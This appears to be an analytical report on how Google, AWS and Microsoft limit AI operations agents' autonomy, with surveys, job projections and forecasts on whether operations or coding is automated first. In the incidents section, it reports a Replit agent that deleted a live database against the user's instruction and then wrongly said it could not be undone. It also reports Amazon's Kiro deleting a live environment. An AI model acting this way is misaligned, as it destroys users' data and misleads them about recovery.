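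## Google's operations agents, and what happens when agents act on production systems

The lag estimates from benchmarks are based on what agents can do, but companies may delegate work to them on a different timetable. A 2026 Google paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues describes in detail how the company divides operations work between agents and people, and several shorter Google publications add to it.

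Google does not want agents to take over everything that conventional software does. In a post accompanying the paper, co-authors Malesevic and Heiser say a process need not move to AI if ordinary automation already handles it, or easily could, and the existing system meets the business's needs. By this reasoning, an agent should not replace Kubernetes' automatic restart of a failed container. Agents get the incidents that fixed rules don't cover, which are probably harder on average. Counting only the incidents that agents resolve would therefore understate how much of their operations companies have automated.

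### From an alert to a repair

When monitoring raises an alert, a system called AI Alert intercepts it before it reaches a person. AI Alert has about two minutes to query monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes and maps of service dependencies. It adds its findings to the alert, including related anomalies, recent releases, similar past incidents and possible causes, with links to the source data. It can't change production systems, so the worst it can do is delay or mislead someone.

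Another system, Detectr, looks for outages that monitoring has missed. It collects complaints from social media, customer support and forums, discards the irrelevant ones, groups the rest and writes a report on each likely outage.

AI Operator is the agent that can act. It runs several investigations in parallel, forming and testing hypotheses about the cause of an incident. It can draw on playbooks (written procedures for known problems), instructions for particular kinds of repair, and examples of how experts investigated similar incidents. If it can't find the cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it hands over to the person on call and posts a record of its investigation so they don't have to start again.

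If AI Operator finds a cause, it chooses a repair and submits it to a separate system, the Actuation Agent, which decides whether the repair can go ahead. AI Operator then waits for a set period. It stops if the alert has cleared and investigates again if it hasn't.

The ITBench results showed that an alert can clear without a sound repair. The Actuation Agent also checks whether the action succeeded, but the paper doesn't describe a test of whether the repair would survive a restart. Repairs that didn't last were the most common kind of failure on Incident-Arena.

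### What the agent may do, and when a person must approve

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes Google's fixed set of standard emergency repairs, including moving traffic elsewhere, rolling back a release, restarting a program and adding capacity. The agent chooses from tools with defined inputs and does not write its own scripts. Each tool has a label for its possible impact, such as safe, reversible or destructive, and high-risk actions get a stricter review.

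The risk of an action depends on when it happens, so the label alone can't show whether the action is safe. Diverting all traffic from one group of machines may be safe on a quiet day but dangerous when regional traffic peaks. A rollback is usually safe, but not while the service is receiving new configuration. Google therefore assesses each proposed action against current conditions, including deployments in progress, other open incidents, the time of day and the service's remaining error budget (the amount of failure its targets allow).

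The Actuation Agent also requires a dry run, which predicts the effects of an action without carrying it out. It checks that the action addresses an open incident and does not conflict with another action under way. Before it diverts traffic, it confirms that the remaining machines have enough capacity. It applies the same checks to requests from people.

Whether a person must approve the action depends on the agent's level of autonomy:

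| Level | What the automation does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | Investigate, approve and carry out repairs |
| 1 | Investigates and suggests a cause | Approve and carry out repairs |
| 2 | Investigates and carries out repairs | Approve each plan first |
| 3 | Acts without approval in specific, well-defined situations | Handle new kinds of incident |
| 4 | Manages a whole incident, changing its approach if a repair fails | No required part |

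AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents. If the Actuation Agent detects higher risk than usual, it moves a level 3 request down to level 2 and asks an engineer for approval. Engineers also have an emergency control that can pause all agent actions or withdraw level 3 permission everywhere.

Other Google sources describe a more cautious practice. In the interview *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, Zelesko, who heads Google's SRE teams, encourages broad use of agents for investigation because it leaves production unchanged. He wants a human in the loop for repairs "at this point" and says Google allows agents only a limited range of actions. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas likewise say their command-line tool makes an engineer confirm every change. The paper may describe a later stage, or Zelesko may have been giving the general rule and leaving out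 minor incidents. Repairs without human approval are probably still the exception at Google.

An engineer's approval doesn't guarantee that a repair will work. In a simulated incident that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, the agent proposed a restart and the engineer judged the plan sound, but the restart failed. The agent then found that similar programs on the same group of machines were healthy, which pointed to a fault in this program or its configuration. The engineer directed it to the source code, and in under two minutes it found a logic error in a recent configuration change. It wrote a patch, which a person still had to review and submit. Google staged the incident, so it illustrates the procedure but not its success rate.

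### Google's own figures

All the results in this table are self-reported, and come from Papapanagiotou and colleagues.

| System | Reported result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Incident Hypothesis, which suggests a cause and ways to check it | 10% less time to mitigate an incident | Number and type of incidents |
| Investigation Dashboards, which gather evidence for engineers | About 44% less time to mitigate supported incidents; 195% more findings from anomaly detection | The comparison group; how many findings were relevant |
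| Detectr | Hundreds of hours less customer impact in total | How Google estimated the hours |
| AI Operator | Has run on thousands of incidents | How many it repaired, how many without approval, and whether it did any harm |

The 10% figure is the most credible because Google compared incidents with and without the suggestions in an A/B test. A 10% reduction would save six minutes on an incident that otherwise takes an hour to mitigate. A 44% reduction would save about 26 minutes, but that figure covers only incidents that the dashboards support. Product teams have built more than a hundred specialised checks for the dashboards, and the supported incidents may be the more familiar ones. A 195% increase means nearly three times as many findings, but each finding is an anomaly that may not be the cause. In SREGym, agents often settled on an anomaly unrelated to the fault.

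Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents, but the paper gives no success rate for AI Operator. An AI judge assesses the investigation, and a program compares the proposed repair with a reference answer. An answer of "roll back" fails unless it names the exact program and version. Google says an agent moves to level 3 or 4 only after sustained success against answers verified by human experts.

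Without the results of these tests, outsiders can't tell why Google limits the agent's autonomy. AI Operator may fail too often, or it may fail rarely but do more damage than Google will accept. Better models would solve the first problem much sooner than the second.

### What Amazon and Microsoft allow

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells an operations agent called DevOps Agent. AWS released a preview on 2 December 2025 and made the agent generally available on 31 March 2026. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, when an alarm arrives, the agent first checks whether the alarm belongs to an investigation already under way, usually looking back 20 minutes. It then investigates and can propose a repair plan.

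Customers could not have the agent carry out such a plan on their AWS resources until 25 August 2026, almost nine months after the preview. AWS's *What's new* gives this date and says that actions that create or modify resources are off by default, so a customer who wants them has to enable them and give the agent a role with the necessary permissions. The standard policy for this role, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), permits almost every action outside account and identity management, so protection has to come mainly from other controls.

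In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) describes and tests those controls. An operator must approve every change, and the agent then receives temporary credentials that cover only that change. The agent can use only actions on a list that AWS maintains. Even with approval, it refuses to delete resources, alter permissions boundaries or pass a role's permissions to another service.

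In Takayama's first test, an application could no longer reach its database because someone had deleted a firewall rule. The agent produced a repair plan but could not carry it out, because the action it needed wasn't on the AWS list. This is a small example of delegation trailing ability. In the second test, a network route was missing. Takayama approved the repair, the agent added the route, and the application recovered.

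AWS has since renamed the product AWS Ops Agent. According to its *Document history*, AWS published instructions on 2 December 2026 for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it and rolling back changes.

Microsoft gives its customers more freedom. Its Azure SRE Agent can run any command in the standard command-line tool for Azure, the company's cloud, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. Commands that only read information need no approval. *Run Modes* describes two settings for commands that make changes. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and waits for an administrator to approve it, while in Autonomous mode it acts immediately and reports what it did.

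By default, a new agent starts in Review mode, but an incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a type of incident, starts in Autonomous mode. The plan's setting takes precedence. A customer who keeps the defaults therefore gets an agent that can change a live system during an incident without asking, provided it has the permissions. But Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. It suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds of incident where the customer always approves them.

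In October 2025, Microsoft's *What's New in Azure SRE Agent* said that by default the agent never made changes to Azure resources without explicit human approval. Either the defaults have changed since then or the statement referred only to the setting for new agents. Review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send an email or post a message without approval unless the customer adds a separate rule.

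| Agent | Can it change a live system without approval? | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Operator | Yes, for minor incidents | Approval for critical operations |
| AWS's agent | No, as of August 2026 | Changes switched off |
| Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent | Yes | Approval for new agents, none for incident response plans |

Agents therefore act alone as standard practice for some incidents at Google and by default in Microsoft's incident response plans, but the AWS product that Takayama tested does not act alone. The settings don't show what customers choose, and none of the three companies' documents gives the share of incidents that agents repair without approval. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Delta Air Lines' chief architect said at an AWS conference in December 2026 that the airline's agents work under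 human supervision and that a switch can cut off an agent within seconds. She was speaking about Delta's agents in general, not only those for operations.

### Approval in coding comes later

An example from AWS's developer blog shows how much more freedom a coding agent gets. The operations agent passes its repair plan to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. AWS runs Kiro without human interaction and gives it advance permission to read and write files and use the command line. Kiro edits the application's code or the file that defines its infrastructure, saves the changes on a separate branch and opens a pull request. The new version goes live only after a developer has reviewed and approved it.

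Both agents need a person's approval before they affect customers. Kiro can fail and start again several times before anyone reviews its work, but the operations agent has to stop for approval before every change to the live system. This is another reason to expect companies to delegate coding first.

The example also offers a way to delegate more operations work. If a team defines its system with infrastructure as code, an agent can prepare many repairs as pull requests for the team to review like any other code. This works for repairs that can wait, but during an outage customers have to wait for the review and deployment as well as the diagnosis. Pull requests also can't clear a backlog or restart a stuck program, because those repairs don't change the code.

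### The Replit database

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. The agent was from Replit, a service for building and hosting software from plain-language instructions. Lemkin had been building an application with the agent for more than a week and describing the experience publicly.

Lemkin said he had told the agent not to make further changes without his permission. It ran a database command anyway and erased records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him, wrongly, that it could not undo the deletion. Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature, but he might not have tried if he had believed the agent.

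The agent could reach the records because the application's development and live versions used the same database. Lemkin had given his instruction only in conversation, and no permission setting enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the agent's role and called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve recovery from backups and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

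Replit's coding agent caused this loss by running a command on a live system, so a review of its code would not have prevented the damage. Separating the databases protects the live data even if the agent ignores its instructions again. This matters because agents often do more than their instructions call for, as Ji and colleagues found.

### Amazon's disputed outages

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December after engineers let Kiro make changes to a live system. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China.

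Amazon acknowledged the interruption but rejected the explanation. It blamed user error, saying the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that any other developer tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. The public accounts include little detail about how engineers restored the service.

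Both explanations can be true, because an agent can choose a destructive action and excessive permissions can let the agent carry it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but that doesn't establish that a person would have chosen to delete the environment. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn against letting an agent work with a developer's standing access. They say the agent should have its own identity and receive permissions only when it needs them. AWS's operations agent refuses to delete resources, so it would have stopped at the step the newspaper describes.

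A second dispute concerned Amazon's shopping business. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported on an internal meeting about a series of outages there. It cited a briefing note that listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. The newspaper also said that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve such changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved code written by AI. It said the engineer in that one incident had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

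These incidents went wrong in different ways:

| Incident | Did an agent act on the live system? | Did AI-written code cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes | No |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Yes, according to the Financial Times; Amazon blames the permissions | Neither account says so |
| Amazon's shopping business, reported March 2026 | No; in one incident an engineer followed an agent's advice, according to Amazon | The briefing note cited AI-assisted changes; Amazon denies that AI wrote the code |

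An outage caused by AI-written code is a coding failure, even though operators have to deal with it. Better tests and reviews might have caught the defect before release. The Replit and Cost Explorer incidents are more direct evidence about delegating operations. The remedies in those cases were tighter access and a separation between development and live data. The wiki incident is a problem for any system that relies on human approval, because a person stood between the agent and the live system and acted on the agent's bad advice.

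A failure rate can't be calculated from three incidents alone. That would require knowing how many changes agents made to live systems without causing harm, and how often people cause similar outages doing the same work.

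## Forecasts, jobs and the arguments about which work is automated first

The approval rules at Google, AWS and Microsoft show what those companies allow now. Forecasts are scarcer, and the main ones are surveys of system administrators and official job projections. Neither directly predicts whether AI will automate operations before or after coding.

### What administrators expected

In a survey published in 2025, most system administrators expected AI to automate log analysis (80%), the choice of which security flaws to fix first (67%) and troubleshooting (55%) by 2027. IT Brew reports these figures without naming the survey, but it is almost certainly the annual one by Action1, which sells software for patching and managing computers. GIXtools' *Sysadmins ready for AI, but skepticism abounds*, a news report with the same usage figures as Action1's survey, also gives the 67% figure, as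 a forecast for the next two years. More than 600 administrators worldwide took part, according to Action1 (2025).

Administrators had made similar predictions a year earlier, and the deadline for those has passed. Action1 (2026) compares what administrators predicted in 2024 with what a new sample of more than 1,000 reported in July 2026:

| Task | Predicted in 2024 that AI would fully automate it by 2026 | Used AI for it in 2026 |
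|---|---|---|
| Log analysis | 83% | 50% |
| Monitoring servers' processors and memory | 70% | 20% |
| Patch management | 67% | 16% |
| Incident detection and repair | 67% | 19% |
| Vulnerability prioritisation | 66% | 17% |
| Compliance analysis | 62% | 28% |
| Troubleshooting | 52% | 47% |

The columns don't measure quite the same thing, because an administrator could have expected AI to automate a task across the industry but not at their own workplace. But the second column counts any use of AI, so the share with full automation must be lower still. AI use came closest to the prediction in troubleshooting, where administrators mostly used it to suggest causes and remedies.

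Expectations barely changed between the two surveys, even though the deadline moved from 2026 to 2027. The figure for log analysis went from 83% to 80%, for vulnerability prioritisation from 66% to 67%, and for troubleshooting from 52% to 55%. Administrators seem to expect automation in about two years whenever someone asks, so the figures for 2027 are weak evidence of when it will happen.

Administrators' actual use of AI has nevertheless grown quickly. In 2024, 26% of 450 administrators used AI for log analysis and 25% for troubleshooting, according to Techstrong IT. Both shares roughly doubled in two years. But using AI for a task is very different from handing the task over to it. Pat Casey, the chief technology officer of ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT work, told IT Brew that agents could do 10% or 20% of an administrator's tasks.

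Action1 surveyed no developers, so its results can't show which kind of work AI will automate first.

### What the official projections show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year employment projections for each occupation, and the latest cover 2025 to 2035. The figures for developers come from the bureau's profile *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, and those for network architects come from another of its profiles. The rest come from WageDex and Assessment.com's *Network and Computer Systems Administrators*, which republish the bureau's data.

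| Occupation | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|
| Software developers | +10% |
| Database architects | +9.4% |
| Computer network architects | +8% |
| Database administrators | −0.1% |
| Network and computer systems administrators | −4.1% |
| Computer programmers | −7.3% |

The number of developers is projected to rise from 1,717,800 to 1,892,600, while the number of administrators is projected to fall from 323,600 to 310,400. On this comparison, operations jobs decline first, the opposite of the forecast. But the bureau counts developers, who design software and may or may not write it, separately from computer programmers, who mainly write, modify and test code, and it projects that programmers' jobs will decline faster than administrators'. The projections show a clearer divide between people who design systems and people who build or maintain them than between coding and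 operations.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Network and Computer Systems Administrators*, from the previous edition, gives three reasons for the decline in administrators: developers who specialise in DevOps are taking over some of their tasks, companies are outsourcing others to network providers, and administrators are automating their own routine work. The bureau does not list AI as a reason, and only the third reason is automation. In the first two cases, a person still does at least some of the work under another title or for another employer.

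The decline may also be faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects. In its previous edition, the bureau estimated that there were 331,500 administrators in 2024 and projected a loss of 13,800 jobs over ten years. Its new estimate for 2025 is 323,600, so more than half of that loss seems to have happened in one year, although revisions to the estimates may account for some of the difference. The outlook for developers has worsened too. In the edition for 2023 to 2033, the bureau projected that their numbers would grow by 17.9%.

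None of these figures accounts for a sudden change in what AI can do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and warns that the method is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. The bureau adjusts for AI only where it sees convincing evidence of a lasting change. The projections therefore carry little weight for anyone who expects agents to take over most of either job within ten years.

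Usage data don't settle which work will be automated first either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* places each occupation in one of four groups, using three estimates of what AI could do and two measures of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The usage measures match conversations to tasks without identifying the user's occupation. If a developer asks Claude how to configure a server, that conversation may count towards an administrator's tasks. No published usage data seem to separate administrators from developers reliably. The categories also don't distinguish replacing workers from helping them. Web developers are in the group with very high exposure, but the bureau projects that their numbers will grow by almost 4%, as TechInformed points out.

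### A forecasting question about coding

Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) asked in February 2025 for the best score on this coding benchmark by the end of that year. The median answer from ten people was 94.2%, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 90.5% to 96.9%. Leading models clustered around 80% early in 2026, well below that range.

Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which the median forecast was mostly accurate for benchmarks related to AI research and development. The ten forecasters who did worse are a small sample and answered only one question, but their error shows how easily a forecaster can overestimate progress near the top of a benchmark's scale, where the remaining tasks may be unusually hard or faulty.

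There seems to be no comparable question about an operations benchmark, so the best guide to which work will be automated first is the arguments that people in the field make.

### The case that operations comes later

Gene Moody, Action1's field chief technology officer, says administrators are comfortable with AI that analyses information and recommends actions, but know that a wrong decision on a production system can have serious consequences. Papapanagiotou and colleagues reason similarly about Google's systems and make an agent's autonomy depend on trust and safety controls. Neither predicts that operations will be automated after coding, but their reasons support that forecast, and we can test some of them with the benchmarks.

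One reason is a shortage of training data. Many open-source projects keep the bug report, the patch and the tests together, so a model can learn from complete examples. Incident records are mostly private and incomplete. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Google's are scattered across chat messages, incident notes and command-line entries, and that reconstructing them by hand is slow.

Google now uses AI to do this. Its IRM-Analyzer system assembles the fragments into a timeline of what the operators did and which causes they considered. When the person on call declares an incident mitigated, software suggests a description of the repair, which they can accept, correct or reject. Their answers become reference data for testing and improving agents. A company with thousands of incidents, unlike one with a few servers, can therefore collect the missing data as part of its normal work. If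 the lack of data were the main obstacle to automation, we would expect operations to lag behind coding by less at Google than elsewhere.

Another argument is that much of a running system's state is hidden. A coding agent can usually read all the code it has to change, but an operator sees only the parts of a live system that someone chose to record and that the operator thinks to check. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that measurements may not show what the system is supposed to be doing. For example, software that has no information about a product launch can mistake the resulting jump in traffic for a fault.

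The benchmarks give this argument mixed support. Agents in DevOps-Gym often took one reading when the problem developed over several minutes. But in Cloud-OpsBench, a different harness more than doubled the share of investigations in which the same model found all the evidence, so better tools can expose much of what seems hidden. The agents in SREGym could have checked the damaged disk but never did, which looks more like a gap in knowledge or judgement than a lack of access.

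There is better evidence for the argument about the harm errors can do, at least as a reason for delegating operations later. In Action1's 2026 survey, 47% of administrators would trust AI to schedule updates, but only 17% would let it decide independently when to patch production servers. The two tasks require nearly the same ability, so the gap probably reflects the consequences of a mistake and whether a person can step in first. Google is also concerned that an agent's mistake can spread faster and affect more systems than a person's.

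This argument is weaker for systems that can tolerate an outage or undo a change. A company might let an agent restart a test server long before it lets one redirect traffic from a payment service. Settings such as automatic database snapshots also limit the damage from a mistake. The potential damage from errors is therefore a reason to expect a long delay in automating work on critical systems, but little or no delay for the rest.

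Feedback is also slower in operations. A test suite can often check a patch in minutes, but a repair may look sound until the next restart. This makes training more expensive. With SREGym's 30-minute limit, one cluster can run only 48 full-length attempts a day. A laboratory with 1,000 clusters could run 48,000, so it can largely make up for slow feedback by paying for more clusters. Verifiers can also shorten some delays by restarting the system immediately, as Incident-Arena does. But more clusters don't help with a failure that takes three weeks to develop, and a verifier can produce such a failure sooner only if its developer knows what triggers it.

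The last argument is that someone must be answerable for a live system. Moody expects experienced administrators to keep authority over high-impact decisions. Only 11% of respondents to Action1's survey would let AI override an existing patching policy. Companies might keep people in charge for the sake of accountability even if agents made fewer mistakes.

But people can be answerable for a system without approving every action. Kief Morris, who writes the website Infrastructure as Code, distinguishes people "in the loop", who inspect each change, from people "on the loop", who design the system that checks the changes. Google's engineers are already on the loop for minor incidents, since they set the limits within which the agent acts alone. Code needs someone answerable too, and coding agents have spread anyway. Accountability is a good reason to expect companies to keep some operators,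 but not to expect those operators to keep doing repairs themselves.

### The case that it comes with coding, or sooner

Morris also comes close to the opposite view, though he does not claim that operations will be automated first. He argues that many operations teams still build infrastructure by hand, even with automation tools, and that routine changes still require manual work from them. He thinks agents could remove that manual work, and he expects the way teams deliver software to change greatly within a few years. He thinks infrastructure specialists will still be essential because they will design the platforms and checks that agents and developers use.

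Part of his case is that infrastructure is increasingly code. Companies that make infrastructure tools are adapting them for agents. HashiCorp publishes instructions that help an agent write, reorganise and test Terraform files, and Pulumi has similar instructions for moving from one tool to another. An agent that is good at coding should also be good at repairs that consist of editing such files.

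However, the file may no longer describe the live system. Engineers call this drift, and it happens when someone changes the system directly, perhaps during an outage, without updating the file. Formae, a newer tool that Infrastructure as Code recommends watching, focuses on this problem. An agent could edit the file correctly and still cause an outage, because applying the file would undo an emergency change that nobody recorded in it. The argument is sound for planned changes to well-kept systems, but much weaker for incidents and for old systems that several people have altered by hand.

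A second argument is that operators work in a terminal, which suits language models. The evidence for this is good, since Claude Code, a coding agent, did at least as well overall on SREGym as the specialised Stratus. But an ability that carries over from coding is unlikely to appear earlier in operations, so this evidence supports coding and operations being automated at about the same time better than it supports operations being automated first.

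People who expect operations work to be automated sooner can also point out that companies automated much of it long before language models. Kubernetes restarts failed containers automatically, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists administrators' own automation as one reason their numbers are declining. Only 16% of administrators in the survey use AI for patch management, but others may have patching software that works well without AI, so the figure doesn't show how much of the task people still do by hand.

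Earlier automation leaves the harder incidents to agents, though. If it fixed 90% of failures and an agent repaired half of the rest, 95% would need no human operator, although the agent's success rate would be only 50%. Estimates of how much operations work is automated therefore depend on whether they include earlier automation or only what agents can do.

Fault injection might remove the shortage of training data. If a trainer could combine any two of SREGym's 3,623 pairs of a fault and a place to inject it, the number of possible incidents would be

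3,623 × 3,622 / 2 ≈ 6.6 million.

Many of those combinations would not work or would be nearly identical, but a laboratory would probably not run out of exercises. Each exercise also comes with a known cause, which real incidents often lack.

Too little variety is a bigger problem than too few exercises. Breaking the same setting in 100 services gives an agent 100 exercises but only one kind of fault. On SREGym, agents did much worse on new kinds of failure than on new problems with familiar faults. Injected faults are also limited to those someone has thought of, whereas serious outages often come from combinations that nobody anticipated. If training an agent on some kinds of fault raised its score on other kinds almost as much as on those it had practised, the shortage of real incident records would matter far less.

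### The case that the order is ill-defined

In *The future of software engineering is SRE*, software engineer Swizec Teller argues that cheaper code won't mean fewer engineers, because keeping a service running for years has always been harder than writing the code. He imagines an accountant who builds a tool that cuts a weekly ten-hour task to one hour. As the business and the accounting rules change, the tool keeps needing repairs, and eventually the accountant can't go on holiday because nobody else knows how to run it.

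In this example, cheaper code has created operations work that an accountant is doing, so a count of administrators would not include it. A company could automate much of its coding and existing operations work and still have more operations work left for people than before.

A simple calculation shows how far agents would have to go to prevent this. Let g be the total amount of operations work compared with today, and s the share of it that agents take over. The work left for people, compared with today, is

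H = g × (1 − s).

If operations work grew in line with the fourfold target for coding that Papapanagiotou and colleagues report, g would be 4:

| Share that agents take over | Work left for people, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 20% (the top of Casey's range) | 3.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | the same |
| 90% | 0.4 times |

If operations work quadrupled, agents would have to take over more than three quarters of it before people had less of it than they have now. But organisations may miss the fourfold target, and operations work may grow more slowly than code, because making four times as many changes to one service doesn't create more services to run. If operations work only doubled, agents would have to do half of it to keep people's workload the same. Better testing could lower that share further by preventing some incidents.

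Official projections support part of Teller's argument. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the industry that provides computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting to grow by 25.1% by 2035, adding 120,400 jobs, mainly because of AI. It also thinks AI may increase demand for developers, to maintain AI systems, and for database administrators, to maintain more complex data infrastructure. Yet it projects that the number of network and systems administrators will fall. So having more systems to run may create more work without adding jobs in the occupation that traditionally did it.

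This is partly because the jobs are merging. The people IT Brew interviewed suggested that administrators might become "system owners" or "AI supervisors", or that their role might merge with that of reliability or platform engineers. Brent Ellis of Forrester thinks one administrator with an AI tool could replace three who each specialise in one type of system. Sandeep Kumbhat of the identity software company Okta expects fewer junior operations jobs and more senior ones. If an administrator became a platform engineer, and the statistics counted platform engineers as developers, they would show one fewer operations job and one more coding job even though the same person was still looking after the same servers.

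Merging the jobs makes it very hard to say which declines first, but it affects the other two versions of the forecast much less. A benchmark can still measure when agents become able to keep a service healthy, and a company can still decide whether to let them do it unsupervised. The order also matters more to people in the merged job, because an engineer will spend more of the week on operations if agents take over coding first, and more on design and review if they take over operations first.

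### Three questions that could be settled

A forecaster could turn these arguments into questions with definite answers. The first is about ability: *Will a result published by 31 December 2027 show an agent passing at least 80% of attempts on Incident-Arena's original 20 tasks, averaged over the reasoning settings tested?* GPT-6 Astra scored 59.0% on this measure when the benchmark came out in October 2026.

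To estimate how long the rise would take, the forecaster can compare odds, as with APEX-SWE. Astra's odds are 0.59/0.41 ≈ 1.44, and a score of 80% has odds of 4. The odds therefore have to grow by a factor of about 2.8. Other benchmarks suggest how fast that might happen. Over about six months, the odds for the best score grew by a factor of 1.45 on ITBench-AA, 2.1 on APEX-SWE's Integration tasks and 3.5 on its Observability tasks. If the odds grow by a factor r every six months, the time needed is

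months = 6 × ln(2.8) / ln(r).

The deadline is about 14 months after the benchmark's release. The last two columns below are judgements that another forecaster might reasonably change.

| Pace | Months needed | Probability that this pace is the best guide | Chance of reaching 80% in time at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | 17 | 40% | 30% |
| APEX-SWE, Integration | 8 | 35% | 85% |
| APEX-SWE, Observability | 5 | 25% | 95% |

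ITBench-AA gets the most weight because it is the only one of the three devoted to operations, and because a change in testing may account for some of the gain on Observability. Even a fast pace doesn't guarantee success, since Astra never passed some of the tasks. The weighted chance is

(0.40 × 0.30) + (0.35 × 0.85) + (0.25 × 0.95) ≈ 0.66.

Someone also has to run the test and publish the result. Benchmarks change quickly, so the developers may replace these 20 tasks with a new set. With a 75% chance of a usable result, the forecast is 0.75 × 0.66, or about 49%.

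The forecast depends most on the assumed pace of progress. It would be 23% if based only on the pace on ITBench-AA, and 71% if based only on the pace on Observability. Raising the chance of publication from 50% to 100% changes the forecast less, from 33% to 66%. To compare operations with coding, a forecaster could ask whether agents will reach 80% on Incident-Arena before they reach it on the coding benchmark FrontierCode. Claude Opus 5.5 scores almost the same on both, so for that model neither benchmark would have a large head start.

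The second question, on delegation, is whether at least 25% of administrators in Action1's 2027 survey will say they would let AI decide independently when to patch production servers. The figure was 17% in 2026. The answer should be known by the end of 2027, because Action1 published its last two surveys in late July.

Action1's past surveys provide a rough base rate. They give seven year-on-year changes between 2023 and 2026 in the shares of administrators who use AI for log analysis, who use it for troubleshooting, and whose employers require them to use AI. Four of the seven were rises of eight percentage points or more. But these figures measure the use of AI, and permission for AI to act alone may rise more slowly. If the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that permission will rise as fast as use has, and almost no chance of an eight-point rise otherwise, the probability of such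 a rise is 0.40 × 4/7, or about 23%. Allowing for a 20% chance that Action1 drops or rewords the question lowers it to about 18%. The forecast depends most on whether administrators who get used to AI's advice also become willing to let it act. If they do, the forecast would be about 46%, with the same allowance for a change in the survey.

The third question is about jobs. *Will the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2026 to 2036, due in 2027, report fewer than 319,000 network and computer systems administrators in 2026?* If the drop from 331,500 to 323,600 repeats, the next figure will be about 315,700. If employment instead falls at the average rate in the latest projection, it will be about 322,300. The threshold is halfway between them, so the probability of a yes is close to the forecaster's confidence that last year's drop was real and will continue. With only two readings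 and a possible revision between them, a probability far from 50% is hard to justify.

The count of developers in the same edition would make the answer more informative. If administrators fell below 319,000 while developers stayed above their 2025 level of 1,717,800, the forecast would look wrong about jobs so far, because operations jobs would have declined first. But this wouldn't show that AI was responsible. The bureau's explanation is that some of the work is moving to developers, which could produce both changes without an agent taking over any of it.
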